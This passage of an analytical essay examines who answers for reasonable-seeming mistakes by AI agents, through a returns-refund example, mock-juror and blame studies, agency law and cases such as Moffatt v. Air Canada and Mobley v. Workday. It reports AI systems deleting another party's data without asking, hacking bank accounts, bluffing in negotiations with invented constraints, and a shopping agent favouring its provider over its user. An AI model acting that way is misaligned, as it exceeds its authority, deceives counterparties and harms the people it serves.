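So the reply identifies someone who has to answer for the refusal, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong. If the shop tested the agent, limited it to modest sums and gave customers an easy way to reach a human, letting it decide returns was probably sensible, and the wrong refusal was a blameless harm. Blaming the shop seems fair if it let the agent close cases without giving customers any way to reach a person.

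Some philosophers accept that nobody is to blame for some harms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures to the occasional collapse of a bridge. Society accepts that nobody may be to blame for a collapse if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while those for AI are still in dispute. Their objection is stronger for a self-driving car than for the returns agent, because the shop can correct a wrong refusal by refunding the customer.

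Someone may still owe the customer something even when nobody is to blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck. Kiener argues that he is "answerable", meaning that the child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. On this account, a person is answerable if they caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did everything the obligation required. Answerability is a moral duty to explain and, unlike strict liability, does not in itself require payment.

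This fits the boots case well. The shop should explain the refusal and apologise for it, even if deploying the agent was reasonable. But many other people also meet Kiener's test. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all be answerable, and he concludes that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. The customer would gain little from a right to explanations from dozens of engineers. She needs one party that has to respond to her, and under her contract that is already the shop.

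The reply about deployment fails when nobody can find the deployer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that keeps running after its owner dies and another whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. A shop that sends out boots is easy to find, but someone harmed by one of these agents would have no deployer they could hold responsible.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

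Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and taught them a simplified legal definition of fault. Each judged two of four invented cases in which the victim had lost $100,000.

One of the cases also involved an agent's assumption. A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, which shared a server with his neighbour's electronics shop. The system found that the server was full, assumed that order data more than a week old no longer mattered, and deleted it without asking. Most of the data belonged to the neighbour, who had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

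In the study, the "deployer" is the company that built and offered the AI system. In the boots case, the model developer and the software firm split that role, so "the AI company" is a clearer name here. The "user" in the server case was the restaurant owner, whose position is closer to the shop's.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% in the server case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used themselves were barely more likely to blame the one in the story, with correlations of about 0.1 that could easily be due to chance.

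In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the user, the victim and the AI company. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the AI company. How much blame leaked depends on where one thinks the AI's share should have gone, as shown by one participant's answers in a case about a leaked manuscript.

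| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the AI company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the AI company should take on the AI's whole share, much as an employer takes on an employee's under vicarious liability. By that standard, the company should have got 55% but got 47%, so eight points leaked, two to the victim and six to the user. The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties keep their relative shares, so it removes the AI's 15% and divides the other figures by 0.85. The second answer matches these rescaled figures apart from rounding, so nothing leaked on this measure. Another participant started with the same four numbers but then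 gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which counts as leakage on both measures.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of their individual verdicts. On the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of these (73%): only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This count excludes two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI and could not be rescaled.

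The 27% is the better evidence that people changed their minds about the humans involved. Much of the 73% comes from participants who kept everyone's relative fault the same, which is a natural way to redistribute the AI's share. Even the 27% may include some people who were just unsure, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times. The 73% does show that lawmakers who think the AI company should bear all of the AI's fault cannot rely on jurors to assign it that way. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, for example, divides fault in certain discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

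The third phase showed participants how their percentages would turn into money. Some learned about contributory negligence, a rule under which a victim with even 1% of the fault receives nothing. Others learned about rules with a threshold at around half of the fault. These rules made little difference. Participants crossed the line that changed the payout in only 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned about rules with no such line. One participant who crossed it cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before.

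This makes even small shifts of fault potentially serious. If a juror moves two points of the AI's fault to a blameless victim, contributory negligence wipes out the whole $100,000. On this evidence, few jurors would notice and move the points back. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any careless AI company or user who can afford it. That would help when fault shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

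The researchers wrote all four cases so that the victim was partly at fault, and the neighbour who ignored two warnings about backups looks much more careless than a customer who tried on her boots. The participants all had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. The boots customer can also rely on her contract, so nobody has to divide up the fault before she gets paid.

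### Sharing the work with an AI

Elish's examples came from famous accidents. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in experiments. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for instance by discriminating against some applicants. The descriptions did not reveal which member had caused the problem. For some participants both members were human, and for others one was an AI. In some versions participants imagined being the human employee, and in others they judged someone else.

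Participants held the human more responsible when the other team member was an AI. In the first study, where participants judged themselves, the average rose from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale. The largest difference was in the second study, where participants judged another employee for a serious lending failure and the average rose from 51 to 66. People tend to avoid blame when they can, so it is striking that participants in the first study accepted more of it when they could have blamed an AI.

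Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy helped explain the effect. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, so they assumed the human had made the real choices. The effect did not seem to depend on how much of a mind they thought the AI had. The researchers did not publish their study plans in advance, and every scenario involved bank loans. But the effect appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

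*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. In its basic scenario, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI did so by hacking into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, blame depended on who had chosen the method. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money, the AI received 74 and the user 50. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well barely changed the ratings.

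The two sets of results are compatible if people blame whoever they think made the choice. In the bank teams, nobody could tell who had made it, and participants assumed it was the human. In the hacking story, participants read that the AI had made it. The shop told its agent to use its own judgement, so an outsider who knew this would probably blame the agent more than the returns manager. Someone who had heard only that "our team and our AI handle returns together" might well blame the manager.

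Carro and Lagnado also found that other details changed how people judged the user. When they added a developer who had skipped its security tests, ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI hardly moved. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the loss, which is some evidence against the idea that a capable AI protects its makers from blame. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A company might therefore look less responsible for its agent if it described the technology in more detail.

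### Are people less forgiving of AI?

If people judged an AI's misjudgement more harshly than a clerk's, the shop would lose more goodwill over the same refusal. Carro and Lagnado tested this fairly directly by swapping the roles in the hacking story, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human broke into the accounts. The table shows the average blame for whoever did the hacking.

| Instruction | AI did the hacking | Human did the hacking |
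|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| To make money | 74 | 94 |

The human received more blame in both versions, but the gap was much smaller when the hacker had chosen the method, which is closer to the boots case.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments with opposite results. In both, an office assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and participants rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in other ways. The 720 participants in the first experiment judged a "chatbot assistant" more harshly than a human personal assistant. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal and described simply as an AI or a human, and the 684 participants judged the AI less harshly. The name and the description changed together, so it is hard to say which reversed the result.

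Earlier research is just as divided. Manoli and colleagues cite several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, but also one in which discrimination by a human caused more outrage than discrimination by an AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human had made mistakes. The two papers also differ in how they describe a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer, which compared a human, a corporation and an AI that had made the same risky decision. Manoli and colleagues report that the AI received less blame when the decision caused harm, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame as relatively similar for all three.

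Hardly any of this research concerns defensible mistakes. Hacking and sabotage are plainly wrong, and a car crash can kill people. Nobody appears to have asked participants to compare a clerk and an AI agent who read the same ambiguous rule in the same reasonable way. The safest conclusion is that people don't consistently judge AI more harshly than humans, and that their judgment depends heavily on the setting and on how much choice the AI seemed to have. But firms should not expect to benefit when people blame the AI less. Manoli and colleagues mention studies of service robots in which people blamed the robot less than the company that deployed it.

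There is better evidence that an AI's mistakes damage the reputation of other AI systems. Participants in the second experiment thought worse of AIs in general after reading about the AI that installed malicious software, but not worse of humans in general after reading about a human who did the same thing. Manoli and colleagues also describe work by Longoni and others, who ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's error lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than an official's error lowered their opinion of other officials.

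This reaction is fairly reasonable when the same agent will make the next decision, because one strict refusal is some evidence of how it will treat the next pair of boots. The refusal is much weaker evidence about another shop's agent, which may run on a different model and apply a policy that defines "unused".

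## When the law treats the agent's act as the company's own

In the boots case, the shop owes the customer her 180 euros under its contract even if nobody was careless. It cannot defend itself by saying that its AI agent, rather than the shop, misread the word "unused". Lawyers call this attribution, which means that a court treats an act as the company's own and holds the company responsible without proof that it was careless.

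Courts readily attribute contracts made by an AI agent to the company, and statements fairly readily. They have much more trouble attributing wrongs such as negligence, because software cannot commit a wrong.

### What a vague instruction authorises

In contract matters, agency law binds a principal to an agent's acts if they fall within the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. It also includes implied authority, which Riedl and Desai describe as permission to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require.

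In their example, a document has to arrive by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. A human assistant who picks the $95 courier over the $75 post stays within this authority, so the principal cannot reclaim the $20 difference. If the assistant instead picked the post, which had always been punctual, and the document arrived at noon, the principal would probably have to bear that loss too, because the assistant had good reason to think the cheaper service would arrive on time.

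The late delivery is a defensible mistake, and it also counts as authorised. The two tests largely overlap, because implied authority depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, and a defensible mistake is one that a competent person could have made on the same information. A principal who gives a vaguer instruction authorises more of these mistakes in advance.

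A human assistant who spent $150 on a courier despite a $100 limit would have to cover the extra $50, as Riedl and Desai explain. The courier may still be able to claim the full price from the principal through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own behaviour leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent may make the deal. A job title, a business card or a company email address can be enough. Here, the courier sees an employee with a company account and doesn't know about the limit. The principal therefore pays the courier $150 and recovers $50 from the assistant. If the assistant is an AI agent, the principal probably still owes the courier $150 but cannot recover the $50 from the agent.

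Apparent authority would matter in the boots case if the agent had instead read "unused" generously and told the customer that her 180 euros were on the way, although the returns manager had told it to refuse anything a customer had worn. The shop put the agent in charge of returns, so she could reasonably believe that it was allowed to approve one. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that companies should not be able to escape such commitments by saying that "the AI went too far", because otherwise nobody could rely on what a company's systems agreed to. But the protection covers only reasonable beliefs, so a customer could not hold the shop to a refund of 180,000 euros.

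### Contracts without a legal agent

The returns agent is not legally an agent, because the standard American definition requires an agent to agree to act for the principal, and software does not agree to anything. No one can make it pay for exceeding its authority either, whereas a human agent may have to compensate both the principal and the outsider.

Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty to their principal. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and buys it at $450 because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. The user asked for a price under $500, so the agent stayed within its authority. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. When the agent is software, a court would have to find some other reason to hold the provider responsible.

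A company is still bound by the contracts its software makes. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, and the federal E-SIGN Act both recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents". Under Connecticut's version of the model law, such a contract can be valid "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites this provision to show that the idea is decades old. According to Gervais and Nay, the intention that contract law requires comes from the company's decision to use the system for transactions.

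These statutes date from around 2000, when automated ordering mostly followed fixed rules. Today's agents can negotiate terms that nobody anticipated. Gervais and Nay had AI agents bargain with each other under broad instructions. Every session ended in a deal, typically within half the permitted rounds, but the agents bluffed by making up budget ceilings and citing cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

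Gervais and Nay conclude that a company which delegates this much discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. They include misrepresentations, for which a principal is generally liable when the agent acts within its authority. Their conclusion seems right where the other side could reasonably take the deal at face value. But the statutes establish only that a contract can form without human review, not whether an instruction to get the best available terms covers, say, a three-year commitment. A court would have to decide that question much as it would for a human buyer, by looking at what the company had authorised and what it had led the other side to believe.

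### When the agent speaks for the company

An early case about a chatbot's statements, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow passengers to claim the reduction after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

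The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It did not rule that a company has to honour whatever its chatbot promises, though people often cite the case as proof of that. The finding on reasonable care was brief, and Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with good records of its testing might have had a better defence. The decision does not bind other courts.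 The chatbot had also contradicted a written rule, so the tribunal did not have to consider a defensible reading of an unclear one.

English law probably makes the same distinction between who made a statement and who was careless. The law firm Slaughter and May, summarising the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms, writes that a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for the business. But to decide whether the business was negligent, the court should look at careless choices in design, testing and deployment, not at the false answer itself.

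A court in Munich went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Its judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned two affiliated publishing companies. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". That search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the feature had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious.

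German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interference with someone's rights. Search engines normally count as indirect interferers, so they have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer because the summary answered the question in its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google alone controlled the algorithms and could have checked the summary against its sources.

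The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the websites behind the links, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the court argued, someone harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* calls this passage the most consequential in the judgment.

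Fault did not matter in the case, largely because the publishers asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims, and a German court can order this without finding that anyone was careless. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation of the order. Compensation under the same part of the German Civil Code normally requires intent or negligence. A business in the publishers' position can therefore get a false statement stopped fairly easily but would have a harder time recovering lost sales.

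The publishers' case was about fabricated facts, but part of the judgment is relevant to misjudgement. The court treated the claim that a publisher was known for dubious business practices as an opinion. German law protects even poorly supported opinions, but this one lost its protection because it rested on a false connection to other companies. The court added that the opinion deserved less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. If other courts adopt this view, a company will be less able to defend its agent's evaluations than an employee's.

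In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That claim is broader than the ruling, which was a preliminary injunction and relied partly on the fact that people can use a search engine without AI summaries. Because the publishers had complained twice, the court also left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. Google said it would appeal.

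But other German courts have been moving in the same direction. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm decision under unfair-competition law that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a wrong summary, but PPC Land reports that it dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

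### Why an AI cannot make its employer liable

A person who has no contract with the company and wants compensation, not just an order to stop, usually has to show that somebody committed a wrong. If an employee committed it in the course of their work, vicarious liability makes the employer pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee with great care. One would naturally expect the same rule for an AI agent doing the employee's job.

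The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected this in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce cannot make law, but the Ministry of Justice supports it and Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). As Master of the Rolls, Vos is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Six lawyers drafted the 130-page statement, which covers only non-deliberate harm, according to the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The consultation draft also left out contract formation, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes, so it did not address when an agent's deal binds a company. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the Taskforce tells readers not to rely on the statement for particular circumstances, but the firm still expects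 it to influence judges.

The Taskforce kept its draft's reasoning that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be vicariously liable. The doctrine still covers human employees. If the returns manager carelessly misused the agent and someone was harmed, the shop could be vicariously liable for her negligence.

Unlike the draft, the final statement makes an exception for non-delegable duties. Whoever owes such a duty remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions two of the Taskforce's examples, an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI causes the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent, the employer or hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Suppose the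 shop lets an agent plan forklift routes in its warehouse and the agent sends a forklift into a worker. The shop could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen the software carefully.

The company's liability is less certain when the AI's decision was defensible. English courts usually describe a non-delegable duty as a duty to make sure that care is taken, whoever does the work. It does not guarantee a good result. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour that many competent radiologists would also have missed, the hospital can argue that the patient received careful treatment. Mishcon de Reya's summary does not address this. Courts will probably have to compare the AI's decision with what a competent professional would have done.

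These duties do not cover every case. Slaughter and May summarise the general English position as being that the victim bears the risk of harm without fault, unless a contract provides otherwise. The server case that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors can illustrate this. In it, an AI system fixing a restaurant's website deleted the neighbouring shop's order data.

Suppose a maintenance firm was doing the work and owed the neighbour a duty of care. A human technician who deleted someone else's data without asking would probably be negligent, and the firm would have to pay. If the firm's AI agent did the same, and everyone who built, chose and supervised the agent had taken reasonable care, the neighbour would have no negligence claim against anybody.

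The result depends on the kind of mistake. The table covers cases with no contract with the victim, no non-delegable duty and no defective product.

| Mistake | An employee made it | An AI agent made it, and the people involved took care |
|---|---|---|
| No competent person would have made it | The employer pays | The victim bears the loss |
| A competent person could have made it | The victim bears the loss | The victim bears the loss |

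Replacing an employee with an agent does not change a company's responsibility for defensible mistakes. An employee who makes a reasonable choice has not been negligent, so the employer has no wrong to answer for. Cases where the agent's decision was reasonable are hard for the law, as they already were with human employees. The Taskforce's position matters for mistakes that would have been careless if a person had made them.

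How often the top right-hand box applies depends on how much care courts expect from the people around the agent. If courts expect a lot, they will usually find that somebody fell short.

### Proposals to treat agents like employees

Ayres and Balkin would remove the difference in the top row. They accept that AI programs have no intentions and are not responsible themselves, but argue that a company should not be able to lower its standard of care by replacing a human with an AI. They would therefore have the law judge the agent's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the company responsible if the agent falls short. An AI that does the work of a fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first, would have to meet the higher standard that applies to fiduciaries.

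A court hearing a negligence claim against a clerk applies an objective standard, deciding whether a reasonable clerk would have acted the same way, regardless of what this clerk was thinking. A court could make the same comparison for an AI agent that has no thoughts to examine. This would also avoid a perverse incentive, since under the Taskforce's approach the maintenance firm can reduce its legal exposure by replacing its technicians with software that makes the same mistakes.

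Ayres and Balkin do not apply the idea consistently, though. When they discuss language models that make up damaging claims about people, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and compare the model to a badly designed product. Its designers would be liable only if they had been negligent in designing or training it. Under that rule, a careful designer would not be liable for a false story that no competent journalist would have published, so the person it harmed would be worse off than if a human had written it. There may be good reasons to treat designers more leniently than a newspaper that publishes the story, but Ayres and Balkin do not explain the difference fully enough.

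Gervais and Nay reach a similar result through *respondeat superior*, the American version of vicarious liability, and think existing law already points this way. An employer who gives an employee wider duties becomes liable for more of what the employee does, and in their view broad instructions to an AI agent should have the same effect. The company usually knows more about what its agent can do than the people the agent deals with, and it decided how much freedom to give the agent. On this account, a company could not use its agent's autonomy as an excuse, because that autonomy is the reason for holding the company liable.

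*Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongful conduct, and the Taskforce objects that an AI cannot act wrongfully. Gervais and Nay answer that the law has always treated intention as a practical tool for assigning responsibility. Courts attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. That is a good reason for lawmakers or judges to extend the doctrine to AI, but it doesn't show that they have already done so. A corporation is also a legal person that can pay damages, so it is not a close precedent for software.

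Both proposals would help the neighbour whose data was deleted, but they would do little for the victim of a defensible mistake, because a reasonable employee could have made the same mistake. To make companies pay for those mistakes too, lawmakers would need strict liability. Companies would then pay for an agent's reasonable decisions even though they do not pay for an employee's.

### The software company as the employer's agent

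An American discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday*, uses agency law to reach the company that supplies the AI instead of the business that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

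Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed part of the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had delegated some of their hiring to it. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from Workday's, which allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

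The "agent" here is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, not its software. The case therefore avoids the problem that software cannot be a legal agent. In the courier example, the agent's act made the principal liable, but under the discrimination statutes, being an agent makes Workday itself directly liable. Employers also cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, according to a statement by Lin quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

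Lin also refused to treat automated decisions differently from human ones. She wrote that such a distinction "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). This resembles Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a person with an AI should not reduce anyone's duties.

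Chang argues that an employer can be a principal even though it cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, because a right to control the agent is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. A lawyer is the client's agent, for example, although the client does not direct the lawyer's professional judgement. Employers can override individual rejections, switch features off, audit the results and end the contract.

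The right to end the contract cannot by itself make Workday an agent, because any customer can stop buying from a supplier. The power to overturn a particular rejection is much better evidence of agency, because it shows that the decision still belonged to the employer. Chang accepts that there has to be a limit and would exclude suppliers of mere tools, such as a database that does not score applicants.

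The claims that survived in 2024 concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case is relevant to defensible mistakes. A recruiter could give a sensible reason for being wary of a two-year gap in someone's employment history. But people with serious illnesses are more likely to have such gaps, so a system that marks down every applicant with one may exclude many disabled people. An employer may be able to justify the practice as necessary for the job, but showing that each rejection looked reasonable on its own is not enough.

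In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue their age claims together. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Chang writes that the group could be the largest of its kind a court has ever approved.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to government agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and in January 2025 the agency that enforces job discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools. Workday has argued that this undermines the age claims, and in March 2026 it asked for permission to appeal before trial. Chang thinks the agency theory is safe because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on the guidance. That is plausible, but no appeal court had confirmed it when Chang's essay appeared in September 2026.

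Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 let most of the case proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she allowed claims under California law, including for people outside the state, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed the claim that employment gaps can serve as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

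Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Lin has allowed the claims to proceed but has not ruled on whether they are true. If Mobley wins, software companies will have a strong reason to leave the final decision with their customers, at least formally. That might not help them, because Lin's reasoning depends on what the software does, and an employer that accepts every recommendation has in practice let the software decide.

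The boots customer could not use this route against the company that built the returns agent, because only the shop promised to refund unused boots. Workday may be liable because the discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer.

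## Negligence and the standard of care for a defensible mistake

People who lose money because of an AI agent's decision and have no contract to rely on usually have to sue for negligence. They need to prove that a person or company failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult after a defensible mistake, because a careful person could have made the same decision. They have to look for carelessness elsewhere, such as in how the company tested, instructed or supervised the agent.

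### The boots case without a contract

The shop owes the boots customer 180 euros under its own returns policy, so she doesn't need a negligence claim as long as it can pay. If the shop goes bankrupt before paying, she might try to get the money from the software firm that built the returns agent, although she has no contract with it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, she would have to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, that this caused her loss and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

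The boots customer would probably fail to show that the software firm owed her a duty of care. A company whose product physically injures someone often owes that person a duty even without a contract. Courts are much more cautious about pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the example of an AI system that wrongly predicts the price of a commodity and leads a company into a loss-making trade. One bad prediction could cost thousands of strangers money, and English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an open-ended group of people. A claimant therefore usually has to show that the defendant took on some responsibility towards them in particular, and the software firm had never heard of the boots customer.

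The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application can owe a duty to people outside its contracts. In its example, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A returns agent is also a narrow application, so a negligence claim is easier to make against its builder than against the model developer, which cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. But the scan example involves physical harm to patients, so it gives little support to a claim for 180 euros.

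If a court did find a duty, the customer would have to show that the firm breached it. The breach might be that the firm never tested the agent on undefined words, or gave it no way to pass doubtful cases to staff.

Causation is a less obvious obstacle. The customer usually has to show that the loss would not have happened "but for" the firm's carelessness. Suppose the firm should have made the agent pass her case to a clerk. The clerk might also have refused the refund, since a competent person could have read "unused" either way. In a civil case, she has to show that the clerk would more likely than not have paid her. If six in ten clerks would have done so, she can recover the full 180 euros, but if only four in ten would have, she gets nothing. Many defensible mistakes raise this problem, because the uncertainty that excuses the agent also makes it hard to show that a human would have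 decided differently.

Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which an AI system deleted a neighbour's order data. That neighbour would have a better claim, because deleting someone else's data without asking is hard to defend and $100,000 is worth suing for. But a court would first have to decide whether the lost data counted as damaged property or only as lost money.

### Reasonable errors by people

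The law was lenient towards reasonable errors long before AI. The main English rule for professionals comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a hospital patient. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* summarises it, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. A doctor who chooses between two accepted treatments is not negligent just because the chosen one turns out worse. Courts judge the choice on what the doctor could have known at the time. If they judged it by the result, every professional who made a difficult decision and got it wrong would have to pay damages, and many would refuse difficult cases.

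A returns clerk is not a professional in this sense, but the ordinary standard leads to the same result. Lawfare describes it as the care a "reasonably prudent person" would have taken, and in the United States a jury usually decides what that care would have been. A jury that thought both readings of "unused" were sensible could not call the clerk careless for choosing one.

It is less clear which standard should apply to the people who build AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a jury decides what was reasonable under the ordinary standard, while the profession decides under a professional standard. A professional standard could strengthen developers who push for better practices, because courts would start to enforce those practices, but it could also protect bad habits. In most of the tests described earlier, models often guessed when a request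 was ambiguous instead of asking. If that is normal for the industry, a developer judged by a professional standard could defend an agent that guesses by showing that its competitors' agents do the same.

### Which decision a court examines

When an AI agent makes a mistake, a court could compare the agent's decision with what a competent clerk would have done, as Ayres and Balkin propose. Or it could examine the company's own decisions to deploy, instruct and supervise the agent.

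English courts will probably examine the company's conduct. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that they will often need to consider which AI system the company tested and deployed, whether the company took reasonable steps to choose a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. If the system learned its behaviour from data, courts will probably focus on what data the developers supplied and how they tested the results. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict.

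Under this approach, a careful company isn't liable when its agent does something no competent employee would have done. But a company can be careless even though its agent's decision was defensible. If the shop never tested the agent and never read its customers' complaints, it can't excuse itself by arguing that the agent's reading of "unused" was sensible. The customer would still have to prove that better testing or supervision would have got her the refund.

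When an agent makes the same decision many times, examining the company also lets a court consider the company's response to complaints. A court that looked only at individual refusals would miss this. The agent's refusal is as defensible after 200 complaints about the word "unused" as it was on the first day, but the shop's conduct is harder to defend. Although the shop may have had no reason to expect trouble at first, after so many complaints it would have to explain why it had neither defined the word nor sent these cases to staff.

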